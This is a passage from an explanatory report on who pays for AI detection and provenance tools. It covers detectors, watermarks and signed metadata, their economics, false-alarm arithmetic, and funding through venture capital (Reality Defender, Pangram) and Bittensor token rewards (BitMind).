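# Who pays for AI detection and provenance tools

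## Detectors, watermarks and signed metadata, and which of them are public goods

AI detection and provenance tools help people find out whether an image, recording, video or text came from an AI system, or where a file came from and what has happened to it since. Newsrooms use them to check footage before publishing it, banks to check callers who may be impostors, and social media platforms to check uploads. The need for them has grown with generative AI, software that produces new media from a short instruction. In a June 2024 poll by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, 43% of respondents aged 16 and over believed they had come across a deepfake, meaning AI-made or AI-altered media that misrepresents someone or something, in the previous six months (*Deepfake Defences*, 2024).

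Most people who benefit from these tools never pay for them. A reader whose newspaper rejects a forged video may not know that anyone checked it. The money comes from investors, the token rewards of a cryptocurrency network, philanthropists, governments and the dues of industry bodies. Some laws now require AI companies to provide a free detector, and there are proposals to charge those companies a cash levy. How well any of these arrangements can work depends on the tool, because the tools differ a good deal in who must cooperate, what they cost and whether anyone can keep non-payers out.

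### Three kinds of tool

A forensic detector is software that assesses from a file's content alone whether AI made or altered it. Most are neural networks. The developer trains the network on many real and AI-made examples until it can tell them apart, and it then gives each new file a score. Whoever runs the detector chooses the score above which a file is flagged. Detection doesn't require cooperation from the company whose system produced the file or the person who posted it. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that forensic detectors are the only option for media that nobody marked at the start.

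A detector's score is reliable only for files like those in its training data. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Chinese technology company Tencent, reports that one detector classifies 98.2% of images correctly on one standard test set but only 76.7% on another. It also reports that several established methods recognise between 0.1% and 46.3% of fakes after someone has re-digitised them, for example by photographing a screen. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a file is real, because the file may come from a generator that was missing from the training data. Even a high score does not show who made the file or why.

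A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI provider (a company offering a system that generates text, images, audio or video) puts into its output and that a matching detector can read. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) describes one common method, in which the provider uses a secret key to bias the many small random choices a model makes during generation, so that certain outputs appear slightly more often than they otherwise would. The detector calculates how probable the pattern would be in a file without the watermark. If that probability is tiny, the file almost certainly came from that provider. Because the provider controls both the watermark and the detector, it can often guarantee a low false-positive rate (the share of authentic items that a detector wrongly flags as AI-made). *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) contrasts this with forensic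 detectors, for which such a guarantee is difficult to give.

Watermarking depends on the provider, though, which can build a detector only for its own watermark. A person with an unknown image may have to try one company's detector after another and still not be sure. Text also has less room for a pattern than images do, and computer code has less than stories. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the marking step, and skilled people can remove the pattern afterwards, so a missing watermark doesn't show whether AI made the content. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), cites methods that strip watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the picture or sound.

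Signed metadata is a record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file and protected by a digital signature. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, writes the main standard and calls these records Content Credentials. Each record has three parts: assertions about what happened to the file ("created", "edited"), a claim that ties those assertions to the signer, and the signature itself (C2PA, 2025). One required assertion cryptographically binds the record to the file's exact contents, so changing the file later invalidates the record unless someone signs a new one. A certificate authority vouches for the signer by issuing the digital certificate that a product uses to sign metadata.

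Signed metadata needs more cooperation than detectors or watermarks. Camera makers, software companies and AI providers have to write the records, certificate authorities have to vouch for them, platforms have to leave them in place, and some app or website has to show them to the viewer. Many platforms lose or corrupt the record when they resize an upload, and anyone can remove it by taking a screenshot. A valid record also doesn't make the content true, since a photograph of a staged scene can have one. Young and colleagues recommend combining signed metadata with a watermark that leads back to a stored copy if the record is lost, but they conclude that no method is foolproof.

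### What the tools cost

Some costs arise once for everybody, however many people use the result. Others rise with every check.

Research belongs to the first group, though it may not be the hard part. For *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025), Richings, Leblanc and colleagues built a detector at the Alan Turing Institute from standard components and trained it on DeepSpeak, a collection of real and fake webcam videos. Given one random fake and one random real video, it scored the fake higher more than 99% of the time. They conclude that simple models are sufficient if the data are good enough.

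Good data are also expensive. Each version of DeepSpeak has well over ten thousand videos, and its makers needed consent from the roughly two hundred people in them. For *DF26* (2026), a newer test set, researchers used seven video generators, some open and some commercial, and paid for access to the commercial ones in March 2026. Most of the detectors they tried did worse on the new videos than on an earlier test set. Researchers will have to pay again to test detectors on next year's commercial generators.

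Detectors also need retraining. The Turing detector, trained on DeepSpeak's first version, caught 98.7% of the fakes in that version's test set. It caught only 64.2% on the second version, which used techniques about six months newer. Part of the drop came from a kind of fake absent from the first version, avatars animated from a single still picture, but detectors in use also meet new kinds of fake. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) found that, in a set-up where generators arrive one after another, even the best of 618 training configurations fell to random guessing within three steps. A single grant therefore buys a detector with a short working life, and keeping it current takes more money within months.

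The clearest cost in the second group is the computing needed for each check. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) describes an image detector made by Miyachi and Uys's own company, BitMind. The detector runs four neural networks on every image, with 1.11 billion adjustable parameters in total. The expense would be barely noticeable for a newsroom with ten doubtful clips a week, but noticeable for a platform that checks every upload. Users of free detectors still bear this cost because they must supply their own graphics processors.

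Signed metadata has different costs. A company that wants its camera or software on C2PA's public list must sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that the product meets the specification and security requirements. Certificates expire, so a record that should outlast its certificate also needs a time stamp from a trusted service. According to Young and colleagues, a camera that works offline needs a protected area in its hardware before anyone can put much trust in its signatures.

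The remaining cost is the staff who read the score and decide what to do about it, which is easy to overlook because no supplier bills for it. Susser and colleagues imagine a professor who learns that an essay has a 68% likelihood of containing AI-made text and concludes, with far too much confidence, that the student cheated. A school usually has one busy teacher to interpret such a number, whereas a court has experts and judges to argue over it.

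### Public, club and private goods

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the supplier can exclude people who do not pay. Both are true of a private good, such as a sandwich, and neither is true of a public good. Many people can share a club good at little extra cost, but the supplier can exclude those who do not pay. The parts of the detection and provenance system fall into different categories.

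| Part of the system | Does one user leave less for others? | Can the supplier keep non-payers out? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research, open test sets, open standards | No | Not after publication | Public good |
| A newsroom's published finding that a video is fake | No | Hardly | Public good |
| A paid detection service | Very little | Yes, through accounts and fees | Club good |
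| An AI provider's watermark detector | Very little | Yes, if the provider wishes | Club good, or close to a public good if free to all |
| Certificates for signing metadata | Very little | Yes | Club good |
| A fraud check fitted to one bank's calls | Yes, in staff time and set-up | Yes | Nearly private |

Ownership matters less here than the terms of access. Young and colleagues distinguish private watermarks, which only a small group such as a company's employees can read; restricted watermarks, which the owner licenses to trusted parties such as journalists; and public watermarks, which anybody can read. A change of policy can move the same software from one class to another.

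Externalities and free riding explain why money tends to run short. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. When a newsroom pays for a check and exposes a forgery, readers of every other newspaper also benefit. When somebody makes a forgery with a cheap generator, newsrooms and banks that had no part in the transaction bear the expense of checking it. Paul Friedl writes in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026) that convincing fakes are now very cheap and fast to produce, while marking and detecting them remain technically demanding and expensive. Free riding means benefiting from something while leaving others to pay for it.

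To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 1,000 newsrooms each value a detector at $2,000 a year, and it costs $500,000 a year to build and keep current. Together they value it at $2 million, four times its cost, so it is worth building. But no newsroom would pay $500,000 for something worth $2,000 to it. If each contributed $500, they would cover the cost. But if the detector will be open to all, each newsroom does best to leave the others to pay, and if enough of them do this, nobody builds it.

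The general rule, which the economist Paul Samuelson set out in 1954, is to provide more of a public good until the summed marginal benefits equal the marginal cost:

MB₁(q) + MB₂(q) + … + MBₙ(q) = MC(q)

Here q is the amount provided, MB₁ is the value of one more unit to the first user (and so on up to MBₙ for the nth), and MC is the cost of that unit. The benefits of a public good are added together because everyone uses the same unit, whereas each buyer of a private good compares the price only with his or her own benefit.

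Retraining is a natural unit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each retraining costs $100,000, and that the first one in a year is worth $300 to each of the 1,000 newsrooms, the second $150 and the third $60. The totals are $300,000, $150,000 and $60,000. The third is worth less than it costs, so the newsrooms should buy two. A newsroom acting alone would buy none, because even the first is worth only $300 to it. The rule is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a detector is worth to each newsroom, and a newsroom that expects to pay in proportion to the value it reports has an incentive to report a low one.

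A company that can shut out non-payers avoids free riding. In the first example, it could charge each newsroom $1,000 a year and cover its costs twice over. But newsrooms differ. If half valued the detector at $3,000 and half at $1,000, the total value would still be $2 million. The company would charge $3,000, because that would bring in $1.5 million, while a price of $1,000 would bring in only $1 million. It would then turn away 500 newsrooms that it could have served at almost no extra cost, which would waste $500,000 of benefit every year.

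People who cannot pay can use free detectors, but these are usually weaker. Deshmukh and colleagues ran 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images. The five paid services had the best typical scores, followed by seven general-purpose AI models, with most of the 24 free detectors behind them. The best free detector, however, was better than any of the general-purpose models at ranking images by how likely they were to be fake. The test used only 100 images, 21 of them real, so the order of individual products means little. The gap between paid and free detectors is more believable, and it is what one would expect if paying customers finance the retraining.

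### The detection dilemma

If serving one more user costs almost nothing, any fee that keeps someone out is wasteful, so the best price would seem to be zero. Detection is more complicated than street lighting because people who make fakes can use the detector too.

*The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) gave a name to the problem that the more accessible a detection technology becomes, the more easily people can get round it. There are two main ways to do so. A skilled person with a copy of the trained detector can train a generator against it until the fakes pass. Someone who can only submit files can keep altering a fake slightly and resubmitting it until a version gets through. By the paper's estimate, this takes an average of 1,000 versions against a detector that is 99.9% accurate. The estimate relies on the rough assumption that each version has an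 independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, but 1,000 attempts are not many for a computer program.

Forgers' queries complicate the classification above. They reduce a detector's value to everyone else, so a detector open to all is not quite a public good. Leibowicz and colleagues go further, arguing that every use makes a detector less likely to work in future, particularly against the most capable opponents.

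Their paper, which grew out of three workshops with ten people from news organisations, technology companies, research and human rights work, ranks five levels of exposure for detectors, from most to least. The developer can publish the trained detector, allow unlimited public queries, publish the design without the trained network, offer a service with controlled access, or not disclose that the detector exists. They do not conclude that detectors should stay secret, because they argue that too little exposure also does harm, as research interest fades and most defenders are left with old tools.

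Leibowicz and colleagues therefore argue for tiered access, in which a small number of trusted organisations would share the strongest detectors. Civil society groups would get weaker versions with a cap on the number of queries, and would vet journalists and others for access, at the risk of losing their own. Files that threatened serious harm would move up the chain to better detectors. Users are unlikely to pay for this scheme. Leibowicz and colleagues expect that outside funders would have to support the organisations doing forensic work for poorer newsrooms, and they warn that without such investment people in poorer countries may have little access at all. Their argument rests on discussion and fictional characters ("Propagandist Paul", "Nation-state Nancy") rather than on measured attacks, so it gives a reason to limit access but doesn't show how many queries a day are too many.

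Watermark detectors share this problem and have another. In most current schemes, the key that reads the watermark can also add it, so anyone who obtains the detector itself, rather than just permission to query it, could mark a real photograph as AI-made. Young and colleagues want safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before any company opens its watermark detector to the public. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's paper on its own image watermark, lists the options as internal use only, access for trusted partners, or access for end users, and notes that what an attacker knows depends on the choice. The European Union's code of practice of June 2026 makes a free public detector the default and reserves staggered access for free-form text. Friedl objects that this opens up detectors for pictures, video and audio, where determined bad actors stand to gain the most.

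Signed metadata largely avoids the dilemma. Checking a digital signature takes only a public key, which can't be used to forge one. Free access for everyone is therefore best, since letting more people verify records doesn't help anyone fake them.

Too much secrecy is a problem elsewhere too. Deshmukh and colleagues complain that outsiders rarely verify the accuracy figures vendors advertise, and outsiders cannot verify a product they are not allowed to query. Susser and colleagues add that the dilemma matters mainly when the question concerns a single file. A platform or university that wants to estimate how much of its material is AI-made can tolerate a watermark that some users evade, because the estimate draws on many files and hardly anyone will bother to remove the watermark from all of them.

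### False alarms

Opening a detector to everyone also changes what people submit to it. An investigator submits files that already look suspicious, while the general public, or a platform that scans every upload, submits mostly authentic ones. For the same detector, the lower the share of fakes among the files checked (the base rate), the more likely an alarm is to be false.

Take 10,000 items of which 1% are fake, and a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real items. There are 100 fakes, and it catches 95. There are 9,900 real items, and it flags 495. That makes 590 alarms, of which 95 are right, or about 16%. Jia and colleagues give the general formula, which in plain letters is

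share of alarms that are right = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of items that are fake, c the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f its false-positive rate. If half the items are fake, as they might be on an investigator's desk, the same detector is right in 95% of its alarms.

When fakes are rare, catching more of them does little to make a detector's alarms more reliable. Even if the detector in the example caught every fake, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise that share to 49%. Srinivasan doubts that even a 1% rate is low enough for uses such as spam filtering or education.

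Detectors also struggle at low false-positive rates. Miyachi and Uys report that their own product, with the threshold set for 1% false positives, caught 24% of the fake videos in a collection that had circulated online in 2024. If 1% of the videos being checked were fake, only about one in five of those it flagged would be fake. An overall accuracy figure can hide this weakness. A program that always answered "fake" would score 79% on *VendorBench-100*, because 79 of its 100 images are fake, and one that always answered "real" would score 99% where 1% of items are fake.

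A platform that checked a million uploads a day with the detector from the worked example would receive 59,000 alarms a day, 49,500 of them false. It could pay people to review them, but staff might well become its largest expense. If it acted on the alarms without review, it would harm photographers and other users by falsely labelling their genuine work, though they had no say in buying the detector.

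## Venture capital: Reality Defender and other detection companies

Several of the best-known paid detectors come from start-ups that depend on venture capital. A venture capital fund collects money from pension schemes, university endowments and rich families and buys shares in young companies. It profits years later if a bigger company buys the start-up or the start-up goes public. Many start-ups fail, so the fund needs the others to grow many times over. A detector company that takes venture capital has to find customers who can pay for that growth.

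### From free service to bank supplier

Reality Defender, a New York company with 55 staff, began as a free service for journalists and election campaigns. It started at the AI Foundation, a San Francisco organisation with a for-profit half that developed AI products and a nonprofit half that worked on protection against AI's harms. In November 2019 the nonprofit launched Reality Defender 2020 to guard the coming American elections, and the AI Foundation described the project as non-partisan and non-commercial. Journalists and campaigns could submit a video through a web page. A set of forensic detectors produced a first report within minutes, and if they flagged the video or could not decide, researchers and fact-checkers examined it by hand. The nonprofit said it aimed to make Reality Defender free for everyone (AI Foundation, *An Exciting Partnership With The Technical University of Munich*).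 In 2020 Microsoft added its own detector, which news outlets and campaigns could at first get only through the project (Microsoft, *New steps to combat disinformation*).

Ben Colman, Reality Defender's chief executive, recalls in *Reality Defender vs the deepfake era*, a profile by Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, that the expected deepfakes did not appear in the 2020 election and that the project was three or four years ahead of the market. Colman, a former vice-president at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, turned the project into a company with Ali Shahriyari and Gaurav Bharaj. The company dates its founding to 2021, while Maginative's *Reality Defender Raises $15M to Detect AI-Generated Content* dates the move away from nonprofit status to 2022.

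Reality Defender had raised a little over $17 million by October 2023. Most of it came from that month's Series A, the usual name for a start-up's first large investment round. The venture firm DCVC led the round, which raised $15 million (Reality Defender, 2023). In *The next cybersecurity battleground*, DCVC justified the investment by citing the large volume of AI-made fraud and an estimate that spending on detection was growing 42% a year.

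A year later new investors brought the Series A to $33 million. Illuminate Financial, a financial technology fund, led the second part of the round and took a seat on the board. In Reality Defender's announcement, Illuminate's Alexander Ross argued that financial institutions stood to lose the most from synthetic media, and offered to help the company sell through the fund's industry contacts. IBM's venture arm and the consultancies Accenture and Booz Allen Hamilton invested as well. Accenture also built the detector into a service for its own clients in finance, media and technology, according to Biometric Update's *Reality Defender expands series A to $33M, integrated by Accenture*.

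The American bank BNY, Samsung's venture arm and Fusion Fund invested next, in April 2025, on undisclosed terms, according to Biometric Update's *Reality Defender secures new investments, wins innovation challenge*. By then Colman was describing a product for call centres, web conferences and other "critical communication channels", as quoted in *Reality Defender Secures Strategic Investments from BNY, Samsung Next, and Fusion Fund*.

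KPMG LLP, the accounting and consulting group's American firm, then took a minority stake in Reality Defender in September 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *KPMG LLP acquires stake in deepfake detection business Reality Defender*). KPMG plans to build the detector into its services for businesses, and the investment will help Reality Defender hire more staff, according to Burt (2026) in *KPMG investment in Reality Defender backs hiring spree to fight deepfakes*.

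Some of these investors are also customers or resellers. AWS lists Accenture and Booz Allen among the customers, along with JP Morgan and government agencies in the United States and Britain. For a small company, these relationships are worth more than the cash, since KPMG's consultants already advise the executives who would sign the contract. The investment also gives those consultants a reason to recommend one detector over others, because their firm would earn a fee for the advice and own part of the company that makes the detector.

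The same profile lists nonprofits and pro-democracy groups as a market the company hopes to reach. The 2019 project set out to serve roughly the same groups for free.

When Reality Defender opened its API (a connection through which other software can send it files) to all developers, it gave each of them 50 free detections a month. In *Reality Defender Launches Free Access to Deepfake Detection API*, Colman argued that protection should not belong solely to organisations with big budgets. The free plan was "particularly contentious internally", according to the company's own *Behind the Scenes*. It covered images and audio at first, but on 5 November 2026, eight weeks after the KPMG deal, the company restricted it to images. The two events may be unrelated. Anyone who wants to check a voice recording now has to pay or ask the sales team for a trial.

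### Why investors prefer banks

Banks are attractive customers because a few large contracts can bring in more money than thousands of small ones. In a hypothetical example, 50 banks each pay $500,000 a year for a detector and 5,000 newsrooms each pay $1,000, so the banks bring in $25 million and the newsrooms $5 million. If keeping the detector current costs $10 million a year, the banks cover this with $15 million left over. A company with only the newsrooms would lose $5 million a year, plus the cost of selling and managing 5,000 small contracts.

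The fund's target return also favors selling to large customers such as banks. Suppose the fund pays $30 million for a quarter of the company, valuing it at $120 million, and hopes for ten times its money. If the company issues no more shares, its value must reach $1.2 billion. If buyers pay ten times annual revenue for businesses of this kind, the company needs revenue of $120 million, which means 240 banks or 120,000 newsrooms. There are enough large banks, insurers and government departments in the world to make 240 such customers conceivable, but it is hard to imagine 120,000 newsrooms with money to spare for detection tools.

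A company can sell to both banks and newsrooms, and the newsrooms' $5 million would add to the banks' $25 million, but staff time is limited. A company of 55 people has to choose whether its engineers spend the next month on live phone calls for banks or on badly compressed messaging-app clips for newsrooms. It will usually prioritize the customer who pays 500 times as much.

Other companies that raised money recently also sell mostly to businesses. Veridox, in Manchester, makes software that looks for faked documents and images in insurance claims. Its founder kept seeing suspect claims while running a car rental business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Veridox raises $6.5M to detect AI-faked images in insurance claims*, lists a Canadian insurer, two law firms and unnamed airlines as customers. Part of the $6.5 million was public money, invested through a fund of the state-owned British Business Bank.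 Veridox will spend the money on sales staff and on a shared workspace for fraud teams, in which one AI agent argues that an image is real, another argues that it is fake, and a third decides.

*Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B* (Singal, 2026) lists a $25 million round for Modulate among the year's investments in voice security. Modulate became known for software that detects abuse in the voice chat of online games, so its early customers were game publishers. Biometric Update's *‘Industrialized deception’ of deepfakes makes 2025 tipping point for detection market* lists five European rounds from 2025, which were smaller, between €1.9 million and €10 million each. Four of them went to companies working on scams, money laundering or false identities.

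GetReal Security raised $17.5 million in March 2025 in a round led by a cybersecurity investor, according to an announcement on the law firm O'Melveny's website. One of its founders, the Berkeley forensics professor Hany Farid, was on the board of the AI Foundation's nonprofit when it launched Reality Defender 2020.

Pangram Labs, which detects AI-written text, is an exception. In SiliconANGLE's *Pangram Labs raises $9M to launch more accurate AI detection* (2026), its chief executive, Max Spero, says the company exists to serve publishers, teachers and journalists. None of them is likely to sign a half-million-dollar contract, but there are many teachers, and they have new essays to check every week. Venture capital can therefore fund tools for small customers if enough of them have a regular need. Investigative journalists and election monitors don't meet that condition, because they are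 few and need detection tools only intermittently.

### Who bears the loss

A bank buys a detector if a fake would cost it more than the detector does. The bank's loss from a fake depends partly on the law, because a bank saves little by preventing a loss it can legally leave with its customer.

Since October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment firms to refund most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into sending a transfer within the country. The rule also covers very small businesses and charities. Firms must refund up to £85,000 per claim but may withhold the first £100. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

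Suppose one bank's customers lose £5 million a year in this way, all of it refundable, and a detector would prevent a tenth of those losses. The detector is worth £500,000 to society. If banks had no duty to refund, the customers would get all of that benefit and the bank would gain only goodwill. Under the British rule, the sending bank saves £250,000, and the banks that would have received the stolen money save the other £250,000. The sending bank would therefore gain by buying a detector that costs £200,000. It wouldn't buy a £400,000 detector alone, even though society would benefit, because half of the savings go to other banks.

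In the scams that this rule covers, the fraudster typically calls the customer, so the bank never hears the cloned voice. A detector in the bank's call centre catches a different crime, in which the fraudster calls the bank and pretends to be the customer. Older laws already put much of that loss on banks. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers if they report them promptly. That law fits Reality Defender's product better than the British rule does. Colman told AWS that the company scans all the voice traffic in and out of clients' call centres.

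Platforms may be the next to pay for detection. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member governments agreed on rules that would make a bank refund customers deceived by someone posing as that bank. A platform that knew of the fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to compensate the bank. Platforms would then have a financial reason to check advertisements for faked videos that lead people to these fraudsters. They mostly lack that reason now because others bear the loss.

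The number of sales such rules have produced is harder to establish. In its article on the 2025 rounds, Biometric Update credits part of the market's activity to the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. It also cites a European Banking Authority opinion urging financial institutions to prepare for deepfakes that defeat their money-laundering checks. The article calls compliance a motivating factor but names no bank that bought a detector because of it, and Biometric Update itself publishes a buyer's guide to detectors.

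Some businesses have a reason to buy detection tools even if no new rule requires it, because fraud loses them money. Examples are an insurer that pays a false claim and a company whose finance department follows instructions given in a cloned voice. The British insurer Aviva reported more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, though only some of them involved AI.

Many other victims have no such buyer. No bank owes a refund to a voter who believed a forged speech, or to a woman whose classmates shared a sexual deepfake of her. These harms may be as serious as a drained bank account, but preventing them does not reduce any large company's losses. This is the main incentive distortion (the gap between what a funding source rewards and what would most reduce harm) in venture funding, and better technology would not remove it.

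### Accuracy claims

A detector company has commercial reasons to keep its trained model secret, because rivals could copy it and forgers could practise against it. Keeping it from forgers also protects the public, as the detection dilemma implies. Neither reason justifies withholding error rates, since a forger learns almost nothing from hearing that a detector wrongly flags one real photograph in fifty. Reality Defender's *Screen incoming media for AI manipulation*, the page on which developers compare its plans, lists prices, programming languages and the three possible verdicts (authentic, suspicious or manipulated) but no false-positive rate, so a buyer can't work out from it how many alarms would be false.

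Published accuracy figures can be worse than none. The software company Workado advertised a text detector as 98% accurate, and the claim covered all types of text, according to Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, alleged that independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose text, where random guessing would score about 50%. Workado had told customers that it developed the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the complaint, the model was trained to classify only academic writing, although Workado marketed it to consumers for checking online content in general.

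The FTC approved its final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may no longer advertise how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report on its compliance for four years, the agency says. The order includes no fine, but each later violation could cost up to $53,088. The case settled without a trial, so no court tested the 53% figure. The order binds only Workado, and competitors need not publish anything they have not chosen to advertise.

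Pangram reports that, on its own benchmarks, its newest text detector wrongly flags 0.0041% of human-written documents, or about one in 24,000. To confirm with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, a tester would need to run about 72,000 human-written documents without a single false alarm, because finding no errors in n documents only rules out rates above about 3/n. Few schools could run a test that large before signing a contract.

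### Selling both generation and detection

Resemble AI sells software that generates and clones voices, as well as a deepfake detector. It raised $13 million in December 2025 for both lines of business, according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud threat continues to spur deepfake detection integration, investment, development*. The company described itself as securing generative AI "from creation to distribution" (Resemble AI, 2025). Google, which makes some of the leading image and video generators, was among the investors through its AI Futures Fund.

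A company that both makes synthetic voices and detects them has a technical advantage. It can generate as many labelled examples as it needs to train its detector, test the detector on a new voice model before releasing that model, and watermark its own output. Detector companies without a generator have to get training examples and early access to models elsewhere. Reality Defender (2025) announced a partnership with Hume AI, a voice company, that gave it early access to Hume's models so that it could prepare for fakes made with similar technology. This arrangement keeps the two businesses separate, but the detector company then depends on the goodwill of a company whose output it is meant to detect.

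When a company sells both a generator and a detector, sales of the generator can increase demand for the detector. The company therefore gains less than others from making its generator hard to abuse, and it has a reason to present the danger as large. In *The growing problem of knowing what's real* (2026), Resemble's chief executive, Zohaib Ahmed, warns that a laptop and a few seconds of sample audio are enough to do what once took a studio. He puts the direct cost of deepfakes in 2026 at $1.5 billion, across more than 1,500 incidents in Resemble's own database. The count may well be right, but it comes from a company that profits from both voice cloning and the fear of it.

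Workado also sold both kinds of product. It was previously called Content at Scale AI, according to the FTC's case page, and under that name it sold software that writes articles for websites alongside a tool for detecting AI text. Investors can have a stake in both businesses even when the start-up does not. Menlo Ventures, which led Pangram's round, is a large investor in Anthropic, whose Claude models write some of the text that Pangram tries to detect. These ties don't prove that anybody weakened a detector or exaggerated a threat, but they are a reason to want test results from people who sell neither product.

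### What a newsroom would pay

Reality Defender's published prices appear to be higher per scan for small users. A $399 plan covers 1,000 scans a month for one user, or about 40 cents a scan if the fee is monthly. AWS's *Reality Defender RealScan* lists 36,000 scans a year at $10,800 (30 cents each) and 120,000 at $25,500 (about 21 cents each) on Amazon's online marketplace.

A newsroom with ten doubtful clips a week would use 520 scans a year. On the $399 plan it would pay $4,788 a year, or more than $9 per clip, because most of the allowance would go unused. The free plan covers 50 images a month but works only through the API, so someone has to connect it to other software. Reality Defender's *Investigate suspicious audio, video + images in your browser* states that the browser version has no free plan. None of the plans therefore suits a reporter who can't program and has one suspicious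 recording.

For a large American newspaper, $4,788 is a small expense, but it may be several months of a researcher's pay at a fact-checking group in a poor country. The list prices are in dollars, with no discount for such groups. *Our Work on AI*, by WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, also names lack of access to forensic expertise as one of the main problems. WITNESS runs a service that puts journalists and fact-checkers in touch with specialists. Even with a cheaper subscription, a small newsroom would still have nobody to interpret the detector's score. It is hard to know how many organisations the price alone turns away, because detector companies don't report who decided not to buy.

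### Do paying customers get better detectors?

The case for venture capital starts with the recurring cost of retraining detectors. Subscriptions bring in money each year to cover it, and investors can fund the first years, when there are few subscribers. Reality Defender needed investors who would wait because, by Colman's account, it was years too early. A philanthropist funding a project to catch election deepfakes might reasonably have closed it after an election in which none appeared.

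Paying customers are also likely to drop a detector that fails. A bank whose detector misses a cloned voice may find out when the real customer complains, and it can count the refunds. It hears about false alarms from honest callers it locked out. After a year, it should know quite well whether the contract is worth renewing.

That discipline depends on the customer finding out the truth. A teacher who wrongly accuses a student may never learn of the mistake, and a person who runs an online review through a text detector has no way to check the answer. Workado's customers couldn't check either, and it took independent testing to expose the problem. Long prepaid contracts also weaken the discipline. Reality Defender's plans on Amazon's marketplace run for 12 months with payment in advance, and a detector can become outdated well before the contract ends.

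Independent tests partly support the defence. Paid services did better in the small comparison by Deshmukh and colleagues. Commercial products also did better than open ones on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that had circulated online, but they did worse than human forensic analysts.

The best result for a start-up is in text detection. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram, two other commercial detectors and an open one on several kinds of writing, including news articles, reviews and CVs. All three commercial products beat the open one. Pangram made almost no errors in either direction, and it was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much AI text. This is a very good result, and much better than Workado's, but the study used about 2,000 human-written passages. Even a flawless score on that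 many could have shown only that the true false-positive rate was probably below about one in 670, which is far from confirming one in 24,000.

A paid detector can be much better than a free one or nearly worthless, and a buyer can't tell which from the price. These tests also don't prove that revenue made the good detectors good, since the companies may have started with better researchers or data.

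The three tests also leave out the product that has attracted much of the money, detectors that judge a voice during a live phone call. All three used stored text, images or recordings. The banks that pay for live detectors have the best evidence of how well they work, but little reason to publish it, because a report of missed fakes would be as useful to fraudsters as to other buyers.

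## Token rewards: BitMind on the Bittensor network

Reality Defender pays its engineers with money from investors and sales. BitMind, another detector company, also uses outside developers, who compete for cryptocurrency tokens in a contest it runs on Bittensor. Bittensor is a network that issues new tokens to people who do AI work. BitMind builds its commercial detector from the winning entries. The winners can sell their tokens for dollars, so the research can start before any customer has paid for it.

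### How Bittensor pays for work

Bittensor keeps its accounts on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers update together. Its main token, TAO, has a supply capped at 21 million. The network consists of subnets, each a contest for one kind of work, such as translation, file storage or deepfake detection. A subnet's owner sets the task and the scoring rules, miners do the work, and validators test and score it. Other token holders can stake their tokens, which means locking them up to support a validator in return for part of its earnings. The more stake a validator has, the more its scores count.

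Since February 2025 each subnet has also had its own token. The network adds a block to the ledger every 12 seconds, and with each block it issues up to one new token per subnet, which the subnet's participants share. By default the owner gets 18%, the miners 41%, and the validators and their stakers 41%, according to Bittensor's *Emissions*. Owners can change the split, but they must leave at least 33% for miners and can give validators at most 50%.

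A miner who wants dollars first swaps subnet tokens for TAO in a pool that holds both, then sells the TAO. The network adds newly issued TAO to these pools. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how much new TAO each subnet received (Lui and Sun, *Bittensor Protocol*, 2025). The amount now depends mainly on the recent average price of the subnet's token, under a formula that Bittensor introduced in June 2026.

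In December 2025, the network halved its issue of TAO from about 7,200 a day to about 3,600. Miners still receive the same number of subnet tokens, but only half as much new TAO goes into the pools where they sell them, which weakens support for the tokens' price.

Bittensor sets miners' pay by taking a kind of stake-weighted median of validators' scores. In an example from Bittensor, three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake, and each divides its points among three miners. The first validator gives 60% of its points to one miner, while the others give that miner 20% and 10%. The network finds the highest score supported by validators with at least half the stake, which is 20%, and lowers the 60% to that level. It does the same for the other two miners. The favoured miner ends up with 26% of the pay, compared with 33.5% under a stake-weighted average. A validator therefore can't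 direct most of the reward to a miner it favours unless it controls about half the stake.

### From a fake image to a payment

BitMind's miners used to run detectors continuously on their own machines. BitMind's *GAS* (2024) reports that miners raced to register for the limited places, some monopolised them, and coordinated attacks flooded machines with traffic to knock them offline. It adds that business customers couldn't send sensitive files to strangers' computers. In August 2025, BitMind launched a redesign in which miners submit their detectors and BitMind runs the best ones on its own infrastructure (BitMind, 2025).

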